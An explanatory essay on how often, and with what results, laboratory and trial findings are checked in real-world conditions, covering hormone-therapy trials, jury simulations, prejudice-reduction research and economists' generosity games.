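The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large American study of women after menopause, shows how much can depend on the choice of target. Earlier observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy was beneficial. The WHI's randomised trials indicated that its risks outweighed its benefits, and far fewer women took it afterwards. But the women in the trials averaged 63 years old, more than a decade past the usual age of menopause, which is when most women consider treatment.

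Rossouw, Aragaki and colleagues later estimated the effects by age in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Diseases in Women With Vasomotor Symptoms* (2025). The table gives their results for women with moderate or severe symptoms such as hot flushes. A ratio of 2 means women on hormones had heart attacks, strokes and related problems at twice the rate of women on a placebo. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

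| Age | Oestrogen alone | Oestrogen with a progestin |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 0.85 (0.53–1.35) | 0.84 (0.44–1.57) |
| 60–69 | 1.31 (0.90–1.90) | 0.84 (0.51–1.39) |
| 70–79 | 1.95 (1.06–3.59) | 3.22 (1.36–7.63) |

These are estimates of *E*(*z*), with age as the moderator. A doctor whose patients are all in their fifties should give the top row a weight of 1 and the other rows a weight of 0. The trials showed clear harm in the oldest women, but not in the youngest. But the intervals in the top row are wide. For the combined treatment, the data are consistent with anything from halving the risk to raising it by more than 50%.

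In November 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cited the participants' age when it announced that the government would remove prominent warnings from hormone products. The US Food and Drug Administration has since removed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warnings on six products. Rossouw objected in a commentary published by the WHI (2025). The trials had included 8,833 women in their fifties, and the combined treatment raised the risk of breast cancer by a similar amount at all ages. The argument from age is therefore reasonable for heart disease but much weaker for breast cancer. The department also said that the hormones in the trials are no longer in common use. If newer hormones act differently, adjusting for age will not make the trial results apply to them.

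Rossouw considers it infeasible to run a trial of whether starting hormone therapy early and continuing it into old age protects women's hearts. Researchers have therefore used observational data, which cover women who do this but lack random assignment. In 2026 VCU Health reported a study based on 20 years of data, in which women who began treatment around menopause had a 22% lower risk of cardiovascular disease than women who did not use it. The women who chose treatment may already have been healthier or better cared for, the kind of bias Rossouw warns about.

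One way to judge such data is to compare them with the results of a trial that measured the same effect. Diener and colleagues describe a 2008 reanalysis of a large observational study of nurses, in which Miguel Hernán and colleagues estimated the same effect as the WHI had, among women 10 to 20 years past menopause. The two sets of results were very similar, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from comparing different women and different effects. This gives some support to using observational data for younger women, though women may choose treatment at 50 for different reasons than at 65.

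### Designs that build the check in

Researchers can also plan the check as part of the original project. The simplest way is to pair a laboratory study with a field study and keep as much as possible the same. *Behavioural Effects and Market Dynamics in Field and Laboratory Experimental Asset Markets* (Andraszewicz, Wu and Sornette, 2020) reports such a pair, in which students traded imaginary assets. In the field study, students on a course traded whenever they liked during six-day rounds. In the laboratory study, similar students completed the whole experiment in two hours. The main findings were the same, but the markets developed quite differently.

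Both groups were students with little or no trading experience, so who took part probably does not explain the difference. But students on the course earned bonus grades, while those in the laboratory earned money. The laboratory group also read a description of what the others had learned through experience. The study is therefore better evidence that the main findings hold under this combination of changes than evidence of why the markets differed. It does not show how professional traders would behave.

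A stronger design would recruit people from one pool and randomly assign them to the laboratory or the field. Coppock and Green found only one study that had tried this, an experiment on newspapers and political knowledge by Jerit, Barabas and Clifford. The random assignment was only partly successful, because different kinds of people may have agreed to take part in each setting.

In health research, Geoffrey Curran and colleagues described another approach in *Effectiveness-Implementation Hybrid Designs* (2012). Researchers usually find out whether a treatment works before they study how to get clinics to use it, but a hybrid trial examines both at once. It may mainly test the treatment while recording how well staff deliver it, mainly test a way of helping staff deliver it while recording how patients do, or give the two questions equal weight.

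This makes a disappointing result easier to interpret. If a stop-smoking course didn't help, the researchers would know how many sessions took place and could ask the nurses why they skipped some. But the researchers may spend money on improving the delivery of a treatment that does not work, so the design makes most sense when there is already good evidence for the treatment.

In *Full-Cycle Social Psychology* (1980), the social psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that researchers start with a behaviour they notice in everyday life, run controlled experiments to find its cause, and then return to everyday settings to test whether the explanation holds. Starting from everyday observation makes it likely that the behaviour is worth explaining, as cognitive ethologists also argue.

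Cialdini and colleagues had already done much of this in *Basking in Reflected Glory* (1976). They observed that more students wore clothes with their university's name on Mondays after its football team had won. In telephone experiments, students were more likely to say "we" when describing a victory than a defeat, especially if the researchers had just told them that they had done badly on a quiz. This suggested that people associate themselves with winners partly to repair their own image. To check that explanation in real conditions, researchers could see on campus whether students who had recently failed a real exam were the most likely to wear such clothes after a win.

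## How often controlled findings are checked later

Jury research offers the clearest count of how often psychologists follow up a controlled finding in more realistic conditions. Bornstein counted 113 jury simulations in the first 20 years (1977–1996) of *Law and Human Behavior*, the main American journal on psychology and law. Students played the jurors in 65% of them, 55% presented the trial in writing, and only two simulations used live actors.

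The simulations became less realistic over the years, although Bornstein thought that repeated complaints from critics and cheaper video equipment might have made them more realistic. The share of simulations with student jurors rose by about five percentage points from each two-year period to the next, and videotaped trials became slightly less common. The journal does not seem to have been unusual. Four other journals published 40 simulations between 1992 and 1996, and in three of the four, most simulations used students and written trials.

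### Comparing one mock jury with another

Bornstein also searched the wider literature, which contained at least several hundred simulations, for studies that tested whether these shortcuts matter.

| | Students compared with other adults | Ways of presenting the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Studies found | 26 | 11 |
| Verdicts differed overall | 5 | 3 |
| The difference in method changed the effect of something else | 2 | 1 |

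When students' verdicts differed, they were usually more lenient. More realistic presentation led to more convictions in two of the three studies where presentation mattered, and to fewer in the third.

The last row matters most for judging the simulations, because it counts interactions. One interaction came from a study of eyewitness evidence, in which experienced jurors paid more attention than students to whether the witness had searched through mugshots and whether the criminal had a weapon. The study found no such difference for eight other features of the evidence.

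Kramer and Kerr (1989), in *Laboratory simulation and bias in the study of juror behavior*, tested whether effects found with a short, simple trial would weaken in a longer one. They gave 529 undergraduates either a short or a long trial, along with different amounts of prejudicial publicity. The length of the trial did not change how strongly the publicity affected them.

These results are reassuring, but most experiments are poor at detecting interactions. Suppose 100 students and 100 other adults serve as mock jurors, and half of each see a credible witness while the rest see a discredited one. If about half of the jurors in each of these four groups of 50 convict, the standard error of each group's conviction rate is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the errors of all four groups, and its standard error is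 about 14 points. If discrediting the witness lowers convictions by 20 points among the other adults and has no effect on students, the experiment would detect this interaction less than a third of the time, so a study that reports no interaction may have missed a large one.

A more basic limitation is that these comparisons are between one simulation and another. A student and a retired accountant who read the same summary both know that nobody will go to prison, so similar verdicts cannot show how either would vote on a real jury. Even these easier checks were uncommon. Of the 113 simulations in *Law and Human Behavior*, 18 (16%) allowed a comparison between kinds of juror and eight (7%) between ways of presenting the trial.

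Evidence from real jurors was even scarcer. Some researchers interviewed jurors after their trials and found, for example, that they understood the judge's instructions poorly, as mock jurors do. This supports the view that simulations describe jurors accurately, but it does not test whether a particular cause has the same effect in court. For such tests, Bornstein could cite mainly Heuer and Penrod's experiments on jurors taking notes and asking questions in actual trials.

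Bornstein and Sean McCabe later reviewed the experiments on real consequences and found no new ones since 1986, according to MacCoun (2005) in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*. The earlier experiments had conflicting results. In some, mock jurors were more lenient than people who thought they were deciding a real case, while in others they were less lenient or no different. Jury researchers continued to make other comparisons. In 1993 MacCoun could find only two experiments that directly compared judges with jurors, but by 2005 there had been considerable progress on that question.

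### Prejudice reduction

Campbell and Brauer (2020) searched research on reducing prejudice for studies with random assignment, a delay of at least a month before measuring the results, and outcomes that matter in people's lives, such as grades, health or staff turnover. They found one, which tested a workshop that taught people mental techniques for overcoming unconscious gender bias. Only one of the study's outcomes improved, and that improvement was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

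The count depends partly on Campbell and Brauer's criteria. They excluded research on helping students from under-represented groups succeed at university, and they mention several other studies that nearly qualified. The later article that describes the same search as finding barely a handful may include some of these in its count. Even a handful would be very few for such a long-established subject.

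The contact hypothesis, one of the best-known ideas in the field, holds that people become less prejudiced when they meet members of another group, especially if they meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of an authority. Campbell and Brauer compare a 2006 meta-analysis of more than 500 studies with a 2018 review that required random assignment and a delay of more than one day before measuring the outcome. The 2018 review found 27 studies, of which 14 had waited at least a month. None of the 27 experimentally varied any of the four conditions. None tested contact with racial or ethnic minorities among people over 25, although many of the people whom employers and police forces want to influence are older.

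In *Prejudice Reduction*, Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020) collected 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019 that tested ways of reducing prejudice.

| What they counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Experiments on brief, cheap interventions, usually under ten minutes | 76% |
| Experiments with college students | Nearly two-thirds |
| Experiments with people in the workplace | 2.2% |
| Outcomes that were behaviour | 7% |

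Researchers never produced more than four field experiments in a year, so these made up at most 52 of the 418 experiments, or about 12%. By 2018 and 2019 researchers were producing 58 experiments a year, of which at most 7% were field experiments. The growth had come mainly from laboratory and online studies.

Tests in real conditions are also scarce for programmes designed for practical use. Paluck and colleagues found 20 experiments on anti-bias, multicultural and moral education, only five of which took place in a school or workplace. Of the six experiments they found on diversity training, only one tested the training as an employer would normally run it.

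Follow-up checks are especially important here because the controlled findings may be exaggerated. The average effect was 0.61 standard deviations in the smallest fifth of the experiments, where 25 or fewer people received the intervention, and 0.19 in the largest fifth, where 78 or more did. Paluck and colleagues see this as a sign of publication bias, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance and journals are more likely to publish significant results.

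There has been some progress since. In *A Brief Pro-Diversity Social Marketing Intervention Improves Grades and Well-Being of Students*, Campbell, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial with 1,799 university students, in which a page of messages about inclusion in the course syllabus improved the grades and well-being of students from marginalised groups. Brauer, who had pointed out the gap in the earlier search, also worked on this trial. But Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, still finds the evidence for real-world interventions remarkably weak.

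### How often psychologists observe behaviour

Other audits address the simpler question of whether social psychologists look at what people do. An experiment that only collects ratings cannot show that its effect changes behaviour, even in the laboratory.

Baumeister, Vohs and Funder (2007), in *Psychology as the Science of Self-Reports and Finger Movements*, coded 304 studies from issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published at ten-year intervals from 1966 to 2006. They counted a study as behavioural if any part of it involved behaviour, even sitting a test. About half the studies from 1966 qualified. The share rose in the 1970s, dropped sharply by 1986 and kept falling. In one 2006 issue with 38 studies, the closest any study came to measuring behaviour was asking participants to choose, from photographs, who would interview them afterwards.

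Doliński (2018), in *Is Psychology Still a Science of Behaviour?*, repeated the exercise with six issues of the same journal from the second half of 2017. Only 18 of 290 studies, about 6%, had behaviour as an outcome. In 17 of the 18, participants were sitting down, for example solving problems or cheating at a computer task. In the other, researchers observed preschool children playing. A study outside these 18 took place in a realistic setting, a flu-shot clinic, but the researchers asked patients how they would like the nurse to treat them and did not record the patients' behaviour. Doliński counted behaviour only when it was an outcome, while Baumeister and colleagues counted any behaviour in a study, so comparing their figures does not give an exact measure of the decline.

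Doliński cites a study by Tomasz Grzyb as an example of what ratings can miss. Train passengers saw someone try to steal from a woman who had briefly left the compartment. They were much more likely to step in when they were the only witness than when there were three. When other people read about the same situation and predicted what they would do, the number of witnesses made no difference to their predictions, so the written version alone would not have shown a well-established effect.

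Stroebe (2018), in *The Task of Social Psychology Is to Explain Behavior*, doubts both that there was a decline and that psychologists need to observe behaviour directly, since they can also infer it from outcomes and other traces. The second point is fair, because school grades or blood-donation records can be better evidence than watching someone in a laboratory. Baumeister and colleagues partly agreed, since they counted archival records of behaviour in their audit.

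A field that seldom measures behaviour is unlikely to be testing many of its findings in daily life, but these figures do not count follow-up checks. A study can measure behaviour in a highly artificial setting, as Milgram's did, and a survey of real jurors can test a laboratory finding without observing behaviour.

### Health research

In health research, the obvious measure is the ratio of effectiveness trials to efficacy trials. Green and Glasgow complain that nearly all the evidence comes from efficacy studies, but they don't give this ratio. They had long campaigned for more effectiveness trials, and without a count it is hard to tell how much they were exaggerating.

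*Prevalence and scholarly impact of observational versus experimental research in health psychology*, a more recent audit by Sheeran, Pei and Rothman, classified the studies in six journals from 2012 to 2016 and the first half of 2024. Observational studies outnumbered experiments by 2.3 to 1. This ratio does not show how often controlled findings are checked in real conditions, because an observational study may be only a questionnaire and need not follow up any experiment. The figures also do not separate experiments under ideal conditions from experiments in ordinary clinics.

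### What the separate audits add up to

None of these audits covers psychology as a whole. Most come from critics who looked where they expected to find a problem, so averaging their figures would not give a rate for the discipline. The rates in perception, memory and child development could be higher or lower.

The audits also count studies, but the share of findings that someone has checked is more important. Suppose 100 studies cover ten effects, and five of the studies are field experiments. Only 5% of the studies are checks, but they cover half of the effects if each tests a different one, and a tenth if they all test the same one.

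A better audit would start with a random sample of findings that psychologists reported in, say, 2005. Researchers would trace the later research on each finding and record the most direct check made. They would also have to decide which findings needed a check, since some experiments only test a theory. Reviews that compare laboratory and field results, such as Mitchell's 2012 review, cannot show how often findings are checked, because they leave out effects that nobody has tested in the field.

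Existing audits of jury research, prejudice reduction research and a leading social psychology journal found that the typical study was done in conditions very different from the ones it was about, and that methods did not become more realistic over the decades covered. In these areas, it is reasonable to assume that a new effect has not been tested in real conditions unless there is evidence that it has.

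### Why checks are rare

The most obvious reason is cost. According to MacCoun, a junior jury researcher could run three or four simple experiments for the price of one that used a filmed trial, volunteers from the jury pool and deliberation in a courthouse. Baumeister and colleagues add that many studies find nothing, and an expensive study that finds nothing can set back a career.

The timing of the decline in behavioural studies fits this explanation. Between 1976 and 1986, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* began to favour articles that reported several studies, and questionnaires are much easier to repeat than observations of behaviour. More recent reforms may have had a similar effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Psychology Research Today Has More Participants, Online Studies, Self-Report Measures* summarises a survey of four journals and notes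 that online studies and self-reports let researchers recruit larger samples cheaply. Larger samples make a controlled finding more trustworthy, but the pressure to recruit them may also discourage researchers from studying people away from a computer.

In the same years, however, psychologists also became more interested in mental processes, and ethics boards became stricter. A board may find it less intrusive to ask people what they would eat than to watch them eat. Baumeister and colleagues could not separate these causes.

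Researchers also have trouble getting access to real settings. Courts rarely let them alter a trial, and companies may refuse to give a programme to some employees and withhold it from others. Campbell and Brauer suggest ways around this. A company can introduce a programme in randomly chosen departments first and in the rest a few months later, which provides a control group without permanently excluding anyone. Many organisations already survey their staff every year or two, so researchers may not need to collect new data. Researchers and the company can also agree beforehand that the researchers will publish whatever they find and that the company may stay anonymous. The syllabus trial was easier to arrange because the researchers could work in university classrooms and only had to add a page to a document that students already received.

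Researchers also have little to gain from checking an effect that has already been published. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* blames this on social psychology's emphasis on innovation. It quotes the economist Richard Thaler, who told social psychologists in 2016 that applied research had never been as respected in their field as it is in economics. Baumeister and colleagues complain that journals give no extra credit for observing behaviour. One of them edited two personality journals and tried hard to accept any article that measured behaviour directly, but received very few. The shortage is only weak evidence that rewards don't matter, because the policy was never advertised and so authors could not respond to it.

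Campbell and Brauer think the rewards for field experiments have improved. They point out that *Science*, *Nature* and other prestigious journals favour randomised experiments that measure consequential outcomes after a delay. This may encourage a few ambitious teams, but it had not led to many more field experiments on prejudice by 2019.

It is often unclear who should check whether a controlled finding holds in real conditions. Researchers develop methods of reducing prejudice, while trainers and managers put programmes into practice, usually without evaluating them. Campbell and Brauer give the example of standardised hiring tests, which seemed a sensible remedy after research showed that employers were biased against Black applicants and women. The evidence suggests that businesses that use the tests end up hiring smaller proportions of women and minorities. Managers can give the tests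 only to some applicants, or decide that a good interview makes up for a poor score. A trial might have revealed this early, but neither the psychologists who had documented the bias nor the businesses that bought the tests had a clear duty to run one.

Finally, some researchers believe that a controlled result is enough. Green and Glasgow show how health institutions built this belief into their rules. The task forces that graded evidence on preventive medicine in Canada from 1979 and in the United States from 1989 looked almost exclusively at internal validity. They gave more weight to results from several studies, but mainly because these had been repeated in similar settings. A team that wanted a higher grade for its programme therefore had more reason to run another efficacy trial than to test the programme in an ordinary clinic.

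Doliński describes a related belief in social psychology, that explaining why people behave in a certain way matters more than showing when they do. He cites a 2017 article by Arie Kruglanski that sets out a theory of how desires lead to action. The article ends with suggestions for further research, including brain studies, but none of them involves observing any action.

The evidence for all these causes consists mostly of experienced researchers' accounts and of trends that happened at the same time. Each cause plausibly contributes, but nobody has shown how much. If cost is the main problem, funders could solve it by paying for field studies, but researchers who think the studies are unnecessary will not apply just because money is available.

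### Whether every finding deserves a check

MacCoun argues that jury researchers have often been right not to test their findings under more realistic conditions. The kind of juror and the way the trial is presented seem to have little effect on the conclusions, so he thinks making them realistic has more to do with "research marketing" than with scientific validity. A small field with little money might learn more from several simple experiments than from one elaborate one.

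MacCoun extends the argument, more cautiously, to real consequences. He argues that real jurors may not think harder than mock jurors, or be less swayed by superficial things such as a defendant's looks. A mock trial is already absorbing, and even very large payments for accuracy do not consistently improve people's decisions in absorbing tasks. It also isn't obvious that real jurors would acquit more often, because real consequences make it worse both to punish an innocent person and to free a guilty one.

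Data from real trials are not always better than experimental data. Juries seem to award larger sums against wealthy defendants, but MacCoun's research suggests that this is because wealthy defendants are often corporations, which differ from individuals in other ways, rather than because jurors are prejudiced against wealth. Researchers can vary wealth separately from those other differences in an experiment, which they can't do with court records.

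The argument is strongest for the features that researchers have compared many times. Another experiment on whether students resemble other adults would probably be a poor use of money, unless it were large enough to detect interactions that the earlier ones could have missed. The argument is weaker for the effects of real consequences. Wilson and Donnerstein found that a defendant's character swayed judgments of guilt only when the verdict was hypothetical, as one would expect if real jurors try harder. The experiments on consequences also contradict one another, which is usually a reason for more research if anything important depends on the answer. MacCoun accepts this condition and thinks a new experiment would be worthwhile if it could help settle a dispute over legal policy, such as how large juries should be, or decide between basic theories of how jurors think.

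A simple rule makes the trade-off clearer. Let *q* be the chance that a check would stop people from making a mistake, *L* the cost of the mistake and *K* the cost of the check. The check is worth its cost if

*qL* > *K*.

Suppose a court system wants to rewrite its instructions to jurors because simulations suggest the new version is easier to follow. Testing the new version in real courts would cost $200,000 and have a 5% chance of revealing a serious problem. The test is worth running if adopting bad instructions would do more than $4 million of harm, which is plausible for a reform that affects thousands of trials. If nobody plans to use the finding, the potential harm *L* is close to zero, and even a cheap test may be wasteful unless the result would improve a theory.

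This supports MacCoun's view that not every finding needs a check, but skipping one is hard to defend in cases like diversity training. Companies spend money and employees' time on the training, so a mistake is expensive, and the few large experiments give little reason to be confident that it works.

### Fields where checks are routine

Drug companies test promising molecules in stages because regulators require it. Social marketing, which uses advertising methods to encourage behaviour such as recycling or healthy eating, has no such regulator, but each project includes a check. According to Campbell and Brauer, a campaign's designers choose a particular behaviour, a particular group of people and a target, such as a 3% increase in recycling, before it begins, and then judge the campaign by whether it meets the target. A campaign that makes people more worried about climate change without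 changing what they do counts as a failure.

This is possible partly because social marketers ask an easier question. They want to know whether one campaign worked in one place, not to find general principles of behaviour. Without a control group, they can also credit their campaign with the effect of an outside event. For example, people may recycle more because the council has just delivered larger bins. Campbell and Brauer want psychologists to choose a real behaviour and measure it, as social marketers do, while keeping random assignment and the interest in theory. Their plan starts with small laboratory and online studies of which behaviours do the most harm and what stops people from changing them. Researchers can publish these studies along the way instead of waiting years for the field trial.

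## What the checks find when they are made

When researchers compare laboratory and field results, the effects usually point in the same direction, but their sizes often differ a lot. Most of the evidence comes from reviews that match laboratory and field effects on the same topics and calculate how closely they correspond.

### Two reviews of laboratory and field results

In "Research in the Psychological Laboratory: Truth or Triviality?" (1999), Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman compared effects found in the laboratory with those found in the field. They searched four journals for meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and kept the 21 that gave separate averages for the two settings. These contained 38 pairs of effects. In one pair, the average effect for social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort when they work in a group, was 0.47 standard deviations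 in the laboratory and 0.25 in the field.

Across the 38 pairs, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73. A correlation of 1 would mean that field effects rose exactly in line with laboratory effects, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Anderson and colleagues concluded that researchers were discovering truth in the laboratory. By 2012 their article had been cited about 150 times, often to argue that a new laboratory finding was likely to generalise.

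The article's data support experiments less strongly than this suggests. In at least 22 of the 38 pairs, the supposed cause is a characteristic of the person, such as gender, age or a habit of blaming oneself for failure. No experimenter assigned these characteristics, so these pairs cannot show that a manipulation has the same effect in both settings. In six of the 38 pairs, the field effect is in the opposite direction, and in a seventh it falls to zero. For example, people who ingratiated themselves with others received better evaluations in university studies (0.38) but slightly worse ones in the field (−0.07). In four of the six reversals, including this one, at least one of the two effects is smaller than 0.1 in magnitude, so the change of direction may mean little.

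Gregory Mitchell repeated the exercise in 2012 with a larger collection. He reviewed more than 1,100 papers and found 82 meta-analyses, which gave 217 comparisons. Some of these, like the jury comparisons, compared an artificial setting with a more realistic one. Studies of forgiveness, for instance, compared reactions to hypothetical and real wrongs.

The overall correlation was 0.64 with all pairs included and 0.71, close to the earlier figure, after Mitchell left out one extreme pair. The average effect was *r* = 0.17 in both settings. But the differences between laboratory effects and their field counterparts had a standard deviation of 0.18, so a typical gap was about as large as the average effect. The averages matched because laboratory effects were too large in some pairs and too small in others.

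Mitchell also found large differences between areas of psychology. The table gives the four areas with the most comparisons, including industrial-organisational psychology, which studies people at work.

| Area | Comparisons | Correlation | Effects that changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 80 | 0.53 | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| Industrial-organisational | 72 | 0.89 | 2 of 71 (3%) |
| Personality | 22 | 0.83 | 1 of 22 (5%) |
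| Statistics and methods | 19 | 0.61 | 4 of 19 (21%) |

Without the industrial-organisational studies, the overall correlation drops to 0.55. The figure for social psychology is also sensitive to exclusions, falling from 0.53 to 0.29 when the one extreme pair is added back.

Of 215 effects, 30 (14%) changed direction between the laboratory and the field. Mitchell left out two comparisons because one effect in each was exactly zero. The table uses the subject categories of a database of psychology articles. When Mitchell sorted the comparisons himself, 18 of 80 effects (23%) changed direction in social psychology, compared with 8 of 96 (8%) in industrial-organisational psychology. This gap is smaller than the one in the table but still large.

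About 23% of small laboratory effects changed direction in the field, compared with 6% of medium ones and 3% of large ones. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. If an effect were *r* = 0.05 in both settings, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05, the two estimates would have opposite signs about 27% of the time. Mitchell counted the signs without testing each reversal, so his figures do not show how many of the 30 reversals were real.

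Textbooks have not always reported the mixed result. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) criticises a social psychology textbook by David Myers and Jean Twenge that cites Mitchell for the claim that field effects have mirrored laboratory effects in many areas, especially when the laboratory effects were large. That claim fairly describes part of Mitchell's article, but the textbook passage does not mention that social psychology had the most reversals, which students of the subject would presumably want to know.

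### What a correlation hides

A high correlation does not mean that effects are the same size in both settings. Suppose four treatments have these effects, in standard deviations:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Field | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The correlation is 1, but every effect falls by three quarters. A school that used the laboratory results to choose between the treatments would correctly pick D, but it would expect four times the real benefit when deciding whether D was worth the money.

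The problem seems milder in research on work. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* (2015) compared 203 pairs of laboratory and field effects. The average effect was *r* = 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field, and the rankings of the two sets correlated at 0.61. That is lower than Mitchell's correlation of 0.89 for industrial-organisational psychology, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the reviews used different collections of studies and the 0.61 compares only the order of the effects. Even so, the 2015 results are a reason not to treat 0.89 as settled.

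A low correlation can also be misleading. If four laboratory effects are 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, and the matching field effects are 0.41, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.39, the correlation is −0.4, although no pair differs by more than 0.03. When all the effects are about the same size, small errors can change their order. This may account for part of social psychology's poor result. About two thirds of its laboratory effects were small, while those in industrial-organisational psychology were spread more evenly across small, medium and large.

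Standardised effects can also differ when the effect itself has not changed. Suppose a training course adds 5 points to people's scores everywhere. Among similar students in a laboratory, scores have a standard deviation of 10, so the effect is 0.5 standard deviations. In a workplace with more varied staff, the standard deviation is 20, so the effect is only 0.25. Anderson and colleagues made the related argument that personality should seem to matter less in the laboratory because students vary less than the general public. In their data, the effect of an aggressive personality on aggression was 0.49 in the laboratory and 0.93 in the field.

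All these reviews compare averages from many studies, which vary less than single results. A correlation of 0.7 between averages is therefore little help in predicting whether one new experiment will hold up outside the lab. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell similarly said that researchers have to judge external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

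### Why research on work might do better

Mitchell suggested in the same interview that psychologists who study work tend to use laboratory tasks that look like real jobs, while social psychologists more often try to produce the right thoughts and feelings with materials that people would not encounter outside the laboratory. If this explains the difference, it counts against the view that the meaning of a situation matters but its surface realism does not.

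Mitchell suggested other explanations. Psychologists who study work have traditionally distrusted laboratory research, so they may design their experiments more carefully to withstand objections about realism. They may also choose effects that other psychologists have already shown to be robust. He doubted that their topics were simply easier to study, since both fields deal with behaviour in complicated social settings.

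The review cannot show which explanation is right because nobody assigned researchers to either style. Agreement also varied within each area. Leadership studies reviewed by social psychologists showed closer agreement (0.93) than those reviewed by industrial-organisational psychologists (0.63), though these figures come from only seven and ten comparisons respectively. Studies of gender differences showed the weakest agreement, with a correlation of 0.28.

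### Matched pairs of experiments

Coppock and Green used a stricter test, looking for randomised experiments in both settings by researchers who had explicitly set out to compare the two. They started with about 80 papers from economics, political science and sociology, and ended up with 12 pairs of studies containing 21 pairs of treatment effects. This avoids the problem with gender and personality, because researchers had deliberately varied the cause in nearly every study.

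The correlation between the ranks of the laboratory and field effects was 0.73. It usually stayed between about 0.6 and 0.8 when Coppock and Green dropped some of the pairs, so it did not depend on one or two studies. Some of the agreement was surprising. For example, small payments did not improve people's performance in the laboratory, and the field result was broadly similar.

Most of the studies were small, with a median of about 40 people per condition. Random error in small studies usually weakens a correlation, and Coppock and Green estimated that the true correlation was about 0.80. But the result depends on how they handled the newspaper experiment by Jerit, Barabas and Clifford, which produced 17 pairs of effects. They included only one pair, and the correlation is 0.56 when all 17 are included.

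Coppock and Green worried most about comparisons that were never reported. They gave a hypothetical example of eight pairs of laboratory and field results with a correlation of only 0.14. If researchers failed to report two pairs in which the field effect was much smaller than the laboratory effect, the correlation among the other six would be 0.76. A few unreported failures could therefore turn almost no agreement into the level of agreement Coppock and Green found, and 12 pairs of studies are too few to rule this out.

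### The economists' dispute over generosity

Economists have argued about laboratory results mainly over games meant to measure fairness and generosity. In a dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division. Usually, more than 60% of dividers give something, and the average gift is roughly 20% of the money. Some economists took results like these as evidence that concern for others matters in many real markets.

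Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, urged great caution about this step. They argued that behaviour in a laboratory also depends on moral considerations, on how closely others are watching, on the context, on who volunteered and on how much money is at stake. They wrote a person's satisfaction with an action *a* as

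*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

where *W* is the value of the money the person ends up with, *M* is the moral cost or benefit, *v* is the stakes, *n* is the strength of the social norm against the action and *s* is the amount of scrutiny. Under an experimenter's eye *s* is high, which makes a selfish choice feel worse. The model therefore predicts that people will be more generous in a laboratory than in a similar situation where nobody is watching.

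List's 2006 study tested sports card dealers in the laboratory and at a card show. The value of a card depends on small differences in condition that most buyers cannot see, so a dealer can easily pass off a poor card as a good one. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, even though the rules did not require it. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. There, dealers rewarded higher offers only when their reputation was at risk. When buyers could not check a card's quality and were unlikely to come back, those who offered more got cards that were hardly any better.

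This is strong evidence that a laboratory can exaggerate how fairly people trade, because the same group of dealers took part in both settings. The evidence that scrutiny was the reason is weaker, since a card show differs from a laboratory in other ways. Levitt and List also cite a laboratory experiment on scrutiny. With ordinary procedures, 46% of dictators gave away at least $3 out of $10, but only 16% did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that two other studies cast doubt on this result.

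Colin Camerer replied that there was "no replicated evidence" that laboratory results in economics fail to generalise to the central features of field data. According to Coppock and Green, Camerer discussed six close comparisons and judged them by different standards. In one pair the effects had the same sign, in another the estimates were similar, and in a third people's generosity in the two settings was modestly correlated. Varying the standard in this way makes agreement easier to find.

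The two sides were also partly talking about different things, the level of a behavior and the effect of a treatment on it. Suppose people give away 40% of their money in a laboratory and 10% in the street, and a photograph of the recipient raises both figures by 5 points. Levitt and List could call this a failure because the laboratory greatly overstates generosity, while Camerer could call it a success because the photograph has the same effect in both places. Coppock and Green compared effects rather than levels, and found a high correlation across their 12 pairs, which include the critics' best-known example, List's card dealers.

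Al-Ubaydli and List later responded to Camerer in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, saying that economists could not draw strong conclusions until they had run more field experiments linking the laboratory to the settings of interest. This seems right, though it also applies to the original criticism. List still supports laboratory experiments. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026), he recalls that economists long thought their subject too entangled and too dependent on context for experiments. If that view had lasted, he writes, they would have had only naturally occurring data, which make causes hard to identify.

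### Whether generous players are generous people

A separate question is whether people's choices in the games predict who will be generous elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, criticised earlier studies for usually comparing one game with one real behaviour. Because the games are so abstract, researchers can find a reason to expect almost any match or to dismiss a failure to find one. They therefore compared several games with several real behaviours.

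They recruited 363 people in London, who came to the laboratory on three days of the same week. On the second day, participants played seven games involving generosity, trust and cooperation. On the third, they did an unrelated task and received £30 in a mixture of notes and coins. As they left, each of them met a research assistant who made one of five requests:

| Request | Share who agreed or gave |
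|---|---|
| Help to carry two light boxes downstairs | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 50% |

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez correlated eight decisions from the games with behaviour in the five situations, and with a sixth measure that combined the three requests for money. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

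The study was better at ruling out strong relationships than weak ones. Only 44 to 73 people faced each request, and only half of them made some of the game decisions. If every true correlation were 0.14, samples of this size would produce only about eight significant results out of 48. The study found only one, but the 48 results overlap too much for that count to exclude a weak relationship.

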